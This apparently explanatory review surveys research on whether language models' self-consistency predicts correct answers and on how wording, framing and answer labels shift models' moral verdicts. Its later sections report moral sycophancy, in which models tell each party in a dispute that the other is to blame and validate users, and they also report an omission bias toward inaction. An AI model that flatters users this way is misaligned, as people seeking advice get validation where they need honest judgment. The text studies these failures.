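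### Asking the same question fifty times

The forecasting studies compare models with each other, which helps people choose one. Someone who already has a model needs to know which of its answers to trust. A common method is to ask the model the same question many times and trust an answer it gives repeatedly. This costs little and needs no answer key, so developers build it into systems that decide when to pass a question to a person or a more expensive model.

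Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 answers to test whether a model's agreement with itself predicts correct answers. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science class asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Ding compared the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one with whether that answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

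The largest model had the weakest link. The table shows the results for the science questions, where "high agreement" means at least 80% of the answers were the same.

| Model | Questions with high agreement | Correct on all questions | Correct when agreement was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
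| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1's answers were the most consistent. When it gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50, it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 48% overall.

Ding also ran a small test of Anthropic's models, with 48 science questions and ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7's answers had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and it got 64% of those right, compared with 58% overall. Agreement was a better guide to accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 63% right overall and 80% when agreement was high. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these error rates are out of date, but a stronger model could still repeat the same wrong answer on questions that are hard for it.

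Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. A model biased toward option C will keep choosing it while the order stays fixed, so a consistency check that changes the order can catch errors that any number of identical repeats would miss.

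The study has some weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Some of the science questions appear to have the wrong answer in the key, which makes the models look worse than they are. Ding later repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with known model versions, and GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller model without being more accurate.

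### Why wrong answers agree

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows which answer it gives most often, and how often. That answer is usually correct when the question is easy, and the occasional different answer is a slip. But on a hard question, the model may give the same plausible wrong answer just as consistently.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such favourites. For each question, they used some sets of answers to estimate how often the model chose each option. They then simulated a new set by drawing options independently at those rates, and compared the level of agreement within it to the level within a real set they had held back. With Ding's data for GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers to the science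 questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement on wrong answers.

These results explain why more repetition doesn't help, since each new answer is another draw from the same distribution, but not why a model tends to give a particular wrong answer.

Majority voting makes a model more accurate on questions it usually answers correctly and less accurate on the others. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model chooses the correct one 70% of the time, the majority of 15 answers will be correct about 95% of the time. If it chooses the correct one only 30% of the time, the majority will be correct about 5% of the time.

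*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows this happening in two small models on the same science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because a few questions improved by as much as 70 percentage points, so voting would look harmless from the averages alone.

### Better models, more stubborn errors

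This problem may not fade as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. In two families of models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

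The remaining errors therefore become harder to spot. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones on a test, while a larger model makes 5 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones. The larger model makes far fewer errors, but repeating the questions would fail to reveal two thirds of them, compared with a quarter for the small model.

Tan and colleagues then tested a popular method that treats variation among answers as a warning sign. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, which random guessing would do half the time. For one small Llama model on science questions, the method did so 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent and 46% when they were self-consistent.

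Asking a different model was more promising. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model had made a self-consistent error. Ding's results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 science questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain options would predict. The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted how often the second model repeated the first one's error, while Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A second model often catches an error, but when it is also wrong, its agreement can be very misleading.

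Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and this makes their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Nothing else about the model changes, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Althoubi measured how likely two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were to match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

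Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their attempts right fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. In Althoubi's results the two effects roughly cancelled, so voting captured about the same share of the possible improvement with or without reasoning on the main set of mathematics problems. Because a reasoning model is right more often, its repeated answer is still more likely to be right overall. But when the model is wrong, a user is less likely to find out by asking again.

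### Agents that take the same wrong path

Similar results hold for agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of steps, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When the runs followed four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

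Agreement between runs is useful for deciding when to answer. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the models, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from about 82% to 88%. Taking the majority answer on every question added at most two points, because an agent that makes a mistake early tends to repeat it in each run. Questions on which Claude behaved consistently accounted for 61% of its errors, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose behaviour varied more.

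On the hardest questions, models were often wrong even when they behaved consistently. The scoring program marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or about 60%. The high rate isn't surprising, since Mehta had defined hard questions as those that the models mostly got wrong.

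A fairer comparison is between consistent and inconsistent behaviour on the same hard questions. Under a more forgiving scoring rule, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate when they behaved consistently than when they didn't. Agreement was still some evidence for an answer, but it wasn't enough to make an answer to a hard question trustworthy.

### When more consistent models make more mistakes

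Consistency can even be misleading. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten leading models agreed with their own work. For instance, a model might give an example of a medical concept and then judge whether that example was valid. The researchers compared the results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as errors.

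Models that agreed more with their own work made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model that scored 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, though, agreement on a concept such as triage didn't predict mistakes about it.

Ten models are a small sample, and the study can't show that consistency caused the mistakes. One possible explanation is that some models label too much work valid. A model that labels everything valid will agree with its own valid examples, but it will also accept bad work. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

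One test seems especially relevant. The model has to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge the explanation. Without this test, the link with medical mistakes became much weaker. Many of those mistakes were also omissions that a lenient reviewer would miss, such as giving roughly the right advice but leaving out when the patient should seek urgent help.

This may explain why the forecasting studies found the opposite. A forecaster can't satisfy the rule for conditional probabilities by being agreeable, because its numbers have to multiply correctly. Approving one's own work is much easier, so a high score on that test is weaker evidence of the work's quality.

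### Applying these results to questions without answers

How often a model's consistent answers are right depends on how hard the questions are, so we can't measure that rate on an exam and assume it holds for the model's moral verdicts. Suppose a model takes an exam with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and we ask each question many times.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
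| Same answer every time | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Correct among these | 88 (98%) | 27 (45%) | 115 (77%) |
| Answers vary | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Most common answer correct among these | 6 (60%) | 14 (35%) | 20 (40%) |

Repeated answers are right 77% of the time across the whole exam, but less than half the time on hard questions. Applying the 77% figure to a new set of hard questions would therefore greatly overestimate how often repeated answers are right. Agreement helps in both columns, but the difficulty of the question matters more.

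The exam studies could sort questions by difficulty because they had answer keys. For moral questions, a tester would need another sign of difficulty. A model's own certainty would not work, since the worst errors in these studies were the ones the model repeated. Disagreement among thoughtful people is probably a better sign. By that measure, "is it wrong to torture someone for fun?" would be easy, and many questions about population ethics or the treatment of animals would be hard. If the pattern for science questions also holds for moral ones, a model's consistency is least informative on the questions people most want help with.

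Disputed moral questions might not behave like science questions. The correlations in this research range from −0.36 to 0.92, depending on the check, the set of questions and the models. Nobody can calculate the corresponding correlation for disputed moral questions, because that would require correct answers.

Researchers can measure the consistency of distant forecasts now and their accuracy once the outcomes are known. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, its contradictions were more than three times as large as when they asked about the next day. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that will be settled by 2028. Anyone can then test whether the forecasters that contradicted themselves least were also the most accurate.

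## How wording and framing change language models' moral verdicts

Language models often change their verdicts on a moral case when testers keep the facts the same but word the question differently. It is harder to tell how much of the change comes from the wording and how much from chance, scoring errors or a change in what the question asks.

### A preference for inaction and a preference for "no"

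For the first study in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule.

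In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, so respect for such rules doesn't explain the bias.

A judge with an omission bias, meaning it favors inaction, can pass a negation check. If it answers "no" to "Should the nurse report her colleague?" and "yes" to "Should she keep quiet?", it has given the same advice twice. To find the bias, a tester has to vary which option counts as doing nothing. According to 404 Media, models and people both chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action. When it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people, people still chose it about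 half the time, but the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average.

The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found a second bias. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so they would advise the nurse against reporting her colleague and also against keeping quiet. People didn't show this bias and, according to an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o was the only model that didn't. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases in the models again.

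Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one fine-tuned (trained further) to be a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases, so these probably came from the chatbot training and not from the original text or from fine-tuning in general. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

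Maier told Dolan that companies can't rely on people's ratings of individual responses to find such biases. That seems right, because a rater who sees only one answer can't tell that it contradicts another. "No, she shouldn't report him yet" and "No, she shouldn't keep quiet" can each look like sensible advice. Maier also noted that the experiments measured what the models advise, not whether people follow the advice.

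### How one bias can reverse some verdicts and spare others

Huang disputes that the preference for "no" is a moral bias at all. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), he summarises effects of this kind with a short formula for the probability *P* that a model approves of an action:

*P* = σ((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*).

Here *θ* is how far the model leans towards approval, and *m* is how strongly the framing shifts that lean. One framing adds *m* to *θ*, and the opposite framing subtracts it. The function σ converts the result into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative numbers approach 0%. *s* describes how decisive the model is. When *s* is small, even a slight lean produces a nearly certain verdict.

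The table applies the same push, *m* = 1, to four combinations.

| | Approves when the framing favours the action | Approves when the framing opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced dilemma (*θ* = 0), hesitant model (*s* = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Balanced dilemma (*θ* = 0), decisive model (*s* = 0.25) | 98% | 2% |
| Clear case (*θ* = 3), hesitant model (*s* = 1) | 98% | 88% |
| Clear case (*θ* = 3), decisive model (*s* = 0.25) | over 99% | over 99% |

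When a decisive model faces a balanced dilemma worded in two ways, the framing settles the verdict. A tester who repeats either version will get the same verdict almost every time and may wrongly conclude that the model has a firm view. High self-consistency therefore doesn't protect a model against framing effects, and can make its verdicts depend more completely on the framing.

The formula also implies that a flip rate depends on the dilemmas as well as the model. The same change in wording or framing reverses verdicts on balanced dilemmas but not on clear ones, so a tester can make any model look more stable by choosing clearer dilemmas.

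### Retelling the same dispute

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured these effects on disputes from "Am I the Asshole?" Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each dispute, and four other models judged them. The judges could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered disputes and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

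Some alterations were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Others added a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The largest retold the whole story from what the researchers call a different point of view. The table shows how often each kind of alteration changed a verdict.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive remarks | Point of view |
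|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |

Overall, surface edits changed verdicts about as often as repeating the same question did, but the models differed. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict almost twice as often after a surface edit as after a repeat. DeepSeek appears to have changed its verdict less often after an edit than after a repeat, which makes little sense.

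This is because the two columns count different things. The noise floor counts a dispute if three identical runs did not all give the same verdict, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of those three. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on a dispute and gives the less common one 10% of the time. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but one further run will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. A noise floor measured the same way as the flip rate would therefore be lower than the one in the table, so surface edits probably do change a few verdicts. Rewriting the story has a much larger effect by either measure.

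It is less clear that the point of view caused that effect. One of the two rewrites told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the original's first person, removed references to Reddit and ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?", and still flipped 21.3%. Both rewrites also came with different instructions and different names for the verdicts.

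Most of the flips occurred without any change of narrator, and some may have been reasonable, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault without being an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a rewrite can subtly change what the characters seem to have intended. The 24.3% average shows that verdicts depend heavily on how people tell a story and ask about it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of narrative viewpoint.

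Persuasive remarks are also hard to interpret because some contain evidence. A narrator who adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" has told the judge something relevant. A remark that other people thought the narrator was wrong increased blame for the narrator the most, by 4.3 percentage points.

The models tended to blame narrators more when they claimed innocence. In one dispute, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming the narrator. If the models simply sided with whoever was asking, the claim of innocence should have made them less likely to blame the narrator.

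### Changing only the instructions

The researchers also changed the instructions without changing the disputes. Normally the model gave its verdict and then explained it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 unaltered disputes. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate field where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Across a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered disputes, the structured ways of asking produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

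Asking for the explanation first might improve a verdict, since the explanation can bring up something important before the verdict is given. Moving identical instructions to another field adds nothing relevant to the dispute, so the resulting changes in verdict are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the question was repeated, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved, compared with 11% for Claude. These figures are rough because each model judged only 100 disputes. The sample also contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it had more ambiguous cases than the forum does.

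When the models received a dispute with no instructions, they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of responses, compared with 38.2% when the instructions asked for a verdict first. About a fifth of their responses to the unaltered disputes gave no verdict. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot usually don't supply a list of possible verdicts, so a test that supplies one may be a poor guide to the advice they receive.

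The overall flip rate for these free responses was 55%, but this is probably too high. Another model sorted the responses into the five verdicts, and it agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of a sample, while the raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a response blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is a more reliable result than the 55% flip rate.

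Four models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4%. When models rechecked their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they rechecked under none. Rechecking may not have caused the disagreement, because difficult disputes make models more likely to recheck and also make their verdicts easier to change.

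### What it means that ambiguous cases flip most

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the models' uncertainty partly predicted which verdicts would flip. They had each model judge 200 disputes 15 times each, then compared the variation in its answers with how often alterations changed its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main text, although the abstract gives higher figures.

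How often verdicts flipped also depended on whom they blamed. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, while those that blamed both parties flipped 50.6%. For verdicts that blamed nobody, the paper gives 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another, both far above 8.9%.

This pattern, which Huang's formula predicts, makes many of the flips less alarming. A model that moves from slightly favouring one side to slightly favouring the other has changed its assessment only a little. Flips also matter less when they don't change whether the narrator is blamed, which was true of 42% of them. An example is a verdict that moved from "the other party is at fault" to "nobody is".

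The average flip rate across all disputes understates the risk for people seeking advice, because flips are concentrated in close cases and people have little need to ask about obvious ones. In a close case, the answer may depend more on how they worded the question than on what happened, and they can't tell this from a one-word verdict.

Stable verdicts aren't necessarily better. Blaming the other party was by far the most common verdict, at 55.6% of verdicts on the original disputes, and a judge that always did so would have a flip rate of zero in this experiment. The models' stability may therefore come partly from clear cases and partly from a habit of taking the narrator's side, and changing the wording of one side's story can't separate the two.

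Moral ambiguity can't fully explain framing effects, because they also occur on questions that have a correct answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics. They might ask whether a post about suing a shop raises a question about courts, and then ask, "This is not a courts question, correct?" The facts are the same, but the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no".

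Models with high average accuracy could still score close to zero when Kim and colleagues required them to get every version right. This measure is very strict because each set of facts produced at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time. Still, the models did make mistakes, and reasonable differences of moral opinion can't explain them.

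### "They should" and "they should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested negation in moral dilemmas more directly. They used 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and must answer "agree" or "disagree".

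Sixteen models answered each version 30 times. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as approval of the action. The table shows their averages converted back to the models' original answers.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
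| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

If a model treats every action as either required or forbidden, the two rates should add up to 100%. The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements whichever way they were worded. Elkins and Chun suggest that these models may react to words such as "rob" and overlook the "not". A general tendency to disagree, similar to the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, would give the same result.

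The American models look almost consistent in the table, but they contradicted themselves much more in some dilemmas than the average suggests. In the robbery dilemma, they agreed with the statement that the man should rob the store in 40% of responses, and with the statement that he should not in only 2%. Disagreeing with both statements isn't strictly a contradiction, because robbing the store could be permissible without being required. But only one of the 198 responses that people later read expressed that view.

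To compare models, Elkins and Chun propose a Negation Sensitivity Index, which is the highest approval rate across wordings minus the lowest. It ranges from 0, when the wording makes no difference, to 1, when it reverses every answer. In the robbery dilemma, the American models' approval rate was 40% for "should" and 98% for "should not", so the index for that pair of wordings is 0.58.

The full index also covers two more complicated wordings that mention the goal as well as the action, such as "He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store." The index therefore partly measures sensitivity to framing in general, despite its name.

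| Model | Index |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 |

Differences between neighbours in this ranking mean little, because with only 14 dilemmas they could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for GPT-5.2 runs from 0.16 to 0.62. The gap between the small open models and the commercial ones is much clearer, though size isn't the only difference between those groups. Reasoning more than halved the index for Grok, a better result than van Nuenen and Sachdeva obtained with different models and a different task. In a smaller test, turning off the randomness in the models' answers raised the index, so noise can't be the main cause.

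All sixteen models came out before 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these scores may not apply to the models people use now.

### Did the models mean what they answered?

Elkins and Chun also checked whether their scoring matched the meaning of the models' responses. Two people read 198 responses, including the explanations, and judged whether each one supported the action. Of the 102 responses that the scoring had counted as approval, 39 did not support the action, and 25 of those opposed it. For example, a model might answer "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" and then explain why robbing it would be wrong.

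About 13% of all responses, and 32% of those from the small open models, contained this kind of conflict between the answer and the explanation. The required format made such conflicts more likely to remain, because the model had to give its answer before its reasons.

Averaged over the sixteen models, automatic scoring shows approval rising from about 28% for "should" to about 42% for "should not". After correcting for the human readings, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support instead falls from 34% to 26%. The human sample is small, especially for the plain "should" wording, and Elkins and Chun still conclude that the instability is real. But much of the swing seems to come from models choosing the wrong word for their view rather than changing it.

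The distinction matters less to a user if the program passes on only the one-word answer, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what a model values. A contradiction between outputs shows an error only if the outputs really are answers to the questions asked. Here a tester can check this by reading the explanations, although an explanation may conflict with the one-word answer without showing which is the model's verdict.

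Automating this check is difficult. When Elkins and Chun used GPT-4o-mini in place of the readers, it recognised clear support and clear opposition well but classified hedged answers and refusals as verdicts. A tester who relied on it would overcount firm opinions, and therefore reversals.

### Driverless cars and the labels on the options

Many claims about what language models value come from experiments that used a single form of question. Oh and Demberg re-examined one such experiment, Takemoto's, which was based on the "Moral Machine" experiment. In each scenario, a driverless car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two groups will die. Takemoto reported that most models' choices resembled people's in important ways, such as saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

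Oh and Demberg first repeated the experiment with 50,000 scenarios and one of the original models, Llama 2 7B, and got virtually the same preferences. When they then relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or declined to choose, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

This was partly because the program that wrote the scenarios hadn't distributed the characters evenly. Where the two groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about three times out of four. Choosing Case 1 also usually saved men over women, old people over young ones, and pets over humans. A model that always picked Case 1 without reading anything would have appeared to hold detailed moral preferences, and always picking the other case would have made it appear to hold the opposite ones.

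When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, one small model, OLMo, chose Case 2 in 99% of them. This failure differs from a framing effect on a moral view, because the model may have had no moral view to affect. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did show some steady preferences, but many of these differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

Even the larger Llama model remained sensitive to trivial changes:

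- Renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of its choices.
- Putting the label "Case 2" before "Case 1", with the scenarios in the same order, changed 37%.
- Replacing "Respond with one word only" with "Can you respond with one word only?" changed 11%.

That last alteration changed 69% of the older Llama 2's choices. Some choices would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated, because the models' outputs were partly random. But that randomness is unlikely to explain figures as different as 11% and 37% from the same model.

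Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments can't be upheld. Their conclusion is convincing for Llama 2 and for the specific preferences that disappeared in the balanced scenarios, but it doesn't follow that no model has stable moral preferences. When they tested scenarios without a real dilemma, the models answered accurately across different prompts, much as one would expect from the formula's clear cases.

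*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) later applied the same kind of test to many more systems, comparing families including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama with people on the same nine preferences. Even with more models or scenarios, a tester still has to put each group under each label equally often to remove a bias towards one label, and should preferably vary the labels too.

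### From a stable verdict to a correct one

Huang recommends asking about each dilemma in every combination of wording and answer order. Effects that push in opposite directions then cancel out, and the tester can estimate *θ*, the model's underlying lean. This estimate is a better basis for claims about what a model values than the answer to any single question. The tester may also find that a confident verdict came mostly from the wording, or that *θ* is close to zero and the model has no real lean.

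But *θ* describes the model rather than the dilemma. Suppose a tester gives a model a hundred balanced versions of the nurse's situation and finds a steady lean towards keeping quiet. The omission bias could produce that result, because balancing "yes" against "no" removes a preference for either word but not a preference for inaction. The tester can call that preference an error only by taking a position on whether doing nothing is morally different from acting.

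*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that anyone who corrects a cognitive bias in a model has to choose how to correct it. Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call. A developer can remove the contradiction by changing either answer. Both changes would improve the model's consistency score equally, but the person on the call would get opposite advice depending on which one the developer chose.

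## Symmetric cases, and principles set against verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites always kept the narrator's side of the story, so they couldn't show whether a model would also side with the other party if that party were asking.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT* with 1,591 disputes from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" They chose posts in which the forum had sided with the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions, answering only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). A model's moral sycophancy score is the share of disputes in which it answered "NTA" to both parties. Scores averaged 48% and ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

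A model that clears someone the forum blamed may be flattering that person, or it may have learned different moral standards from the forum's. Presenting the dispute from each party's side helps to tell these apart, because different standards could lead the model to favour the person the forum blamed, but not to favour each party in turn.

### Can both parties be in the right?

In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". The mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter "young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o answered "NTA" ("not the asshole") to both.

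On the forum, "NTA" means that the narrator isn't to blame and the other party is. GPT-4o's two answers therefore come to this:

- To the daughter: your mother is to blame and you aren't.
- To the mother: your daughter is to blame and you aren't.

These can't both be true, whatever one thinks about insults or about helping one's parents.

But the models weren't allowed to use the forum's verdict for disputes in which nobody is to blame. A model that blamed nobody would have had to answer "NTA" twice, which would not have been a contradiction. It seems quite possible that nobody is to blame in an example pair from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). A 15-year-old asks about getting angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about having gone. The anger may have been understandable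 and the evening out acceptable. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring "nobody is at fault" and "both are at fault" separately from a verdict that clears the person asking.

The score also leaves out contradictions in which a model blames both parties. Suppose one model clears both parties in 40 of 100 quarrels, another blames both in 40, and each judges its other 60 consistently. The first scores 40% and the second scores zero, although they are equally inconsistent by the forum's definitions. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would clear both parties 25% of the time. A score of 15% is therefore better than chance, but a model could also get it by tending to blame narrators.

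Another difficulty is that the two accounts may contain different facts. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If the mother's version left out the insult, a model would have good reason to clear her. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but a substantial amount remained.

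Even an accurate account of a quarrel tends to favor the person telling it, and a judge who hears only one side may reasonably believe it. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the user. If the models were mainly flattering users, this should have lowered their scores a lot. But GPT-4o's score fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The test may therefore partly measure how readily models accept a one-sided story, whoever tells it. That is still a problem for someone who wants advice about a quarrel, since the model will usually get only their side.

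In a separate part of the test, the models answered in their own words and offered emotional validation to both parties in 60% of disputes. A friend can sympathise with two people who are angry with each other without contradiction, unless the friend tells each of them that the other is to blame.

### Newer models

Klem and Peters repeated the test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model both through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, and through its public chat website. The table compares their results with those of the original study, which used APIs or similar developer tools.

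| Company | Original study | Newer model, API | Newer model, chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 11% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 21% |
| Anthropic | 15% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 22% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 38% |
| OpenAI | 22% (GPT-5) | 20% (ChatGPT-5.3) | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 65% (V3) | 82% (V4-Flash) | 43% |

The API results show no general improvement from one generation to the next. All four companies have released newer models since, so the exact rates may be out of date.

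Tests run through an API may not show how a chatbot behaves on its website. Most researchers use APIs because they are convenient, but three of the four models cleared both parties about twice as often on the website. Companies add instructions to their websites, often to make the chatbot warmer, and this may be the cause, though Klem and Peters couldn't test it. They suggest that DeepSeek's opposite result may partly reflect the value Chinese culture places on social harmony. That doesn't seem to explain much, since the same Chinese company runs both the website and the API.

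Chance doesn't explain these results either. Klem and Peters submitted every pair to the websites three times, and 91% of the pairs got the same classification each time.

*Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested romantic advice from both partners' perspectives and found that moral sycophancy increased as the conversation went on, much more in GPT-5 Mini than in Gemini 3 Flash. A test that stops after one answer would not detect this increase.

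Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, the stage in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The models' average scores on the ELEPHANT measures of validation, indirectness and framing were between 75% and 84% before preference training and between 74% and 87% at the end. These averages exclude the verdicts on both parties, which measure moral sycophancy, so that form could develop differently during training.

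### Swapping the people in danger

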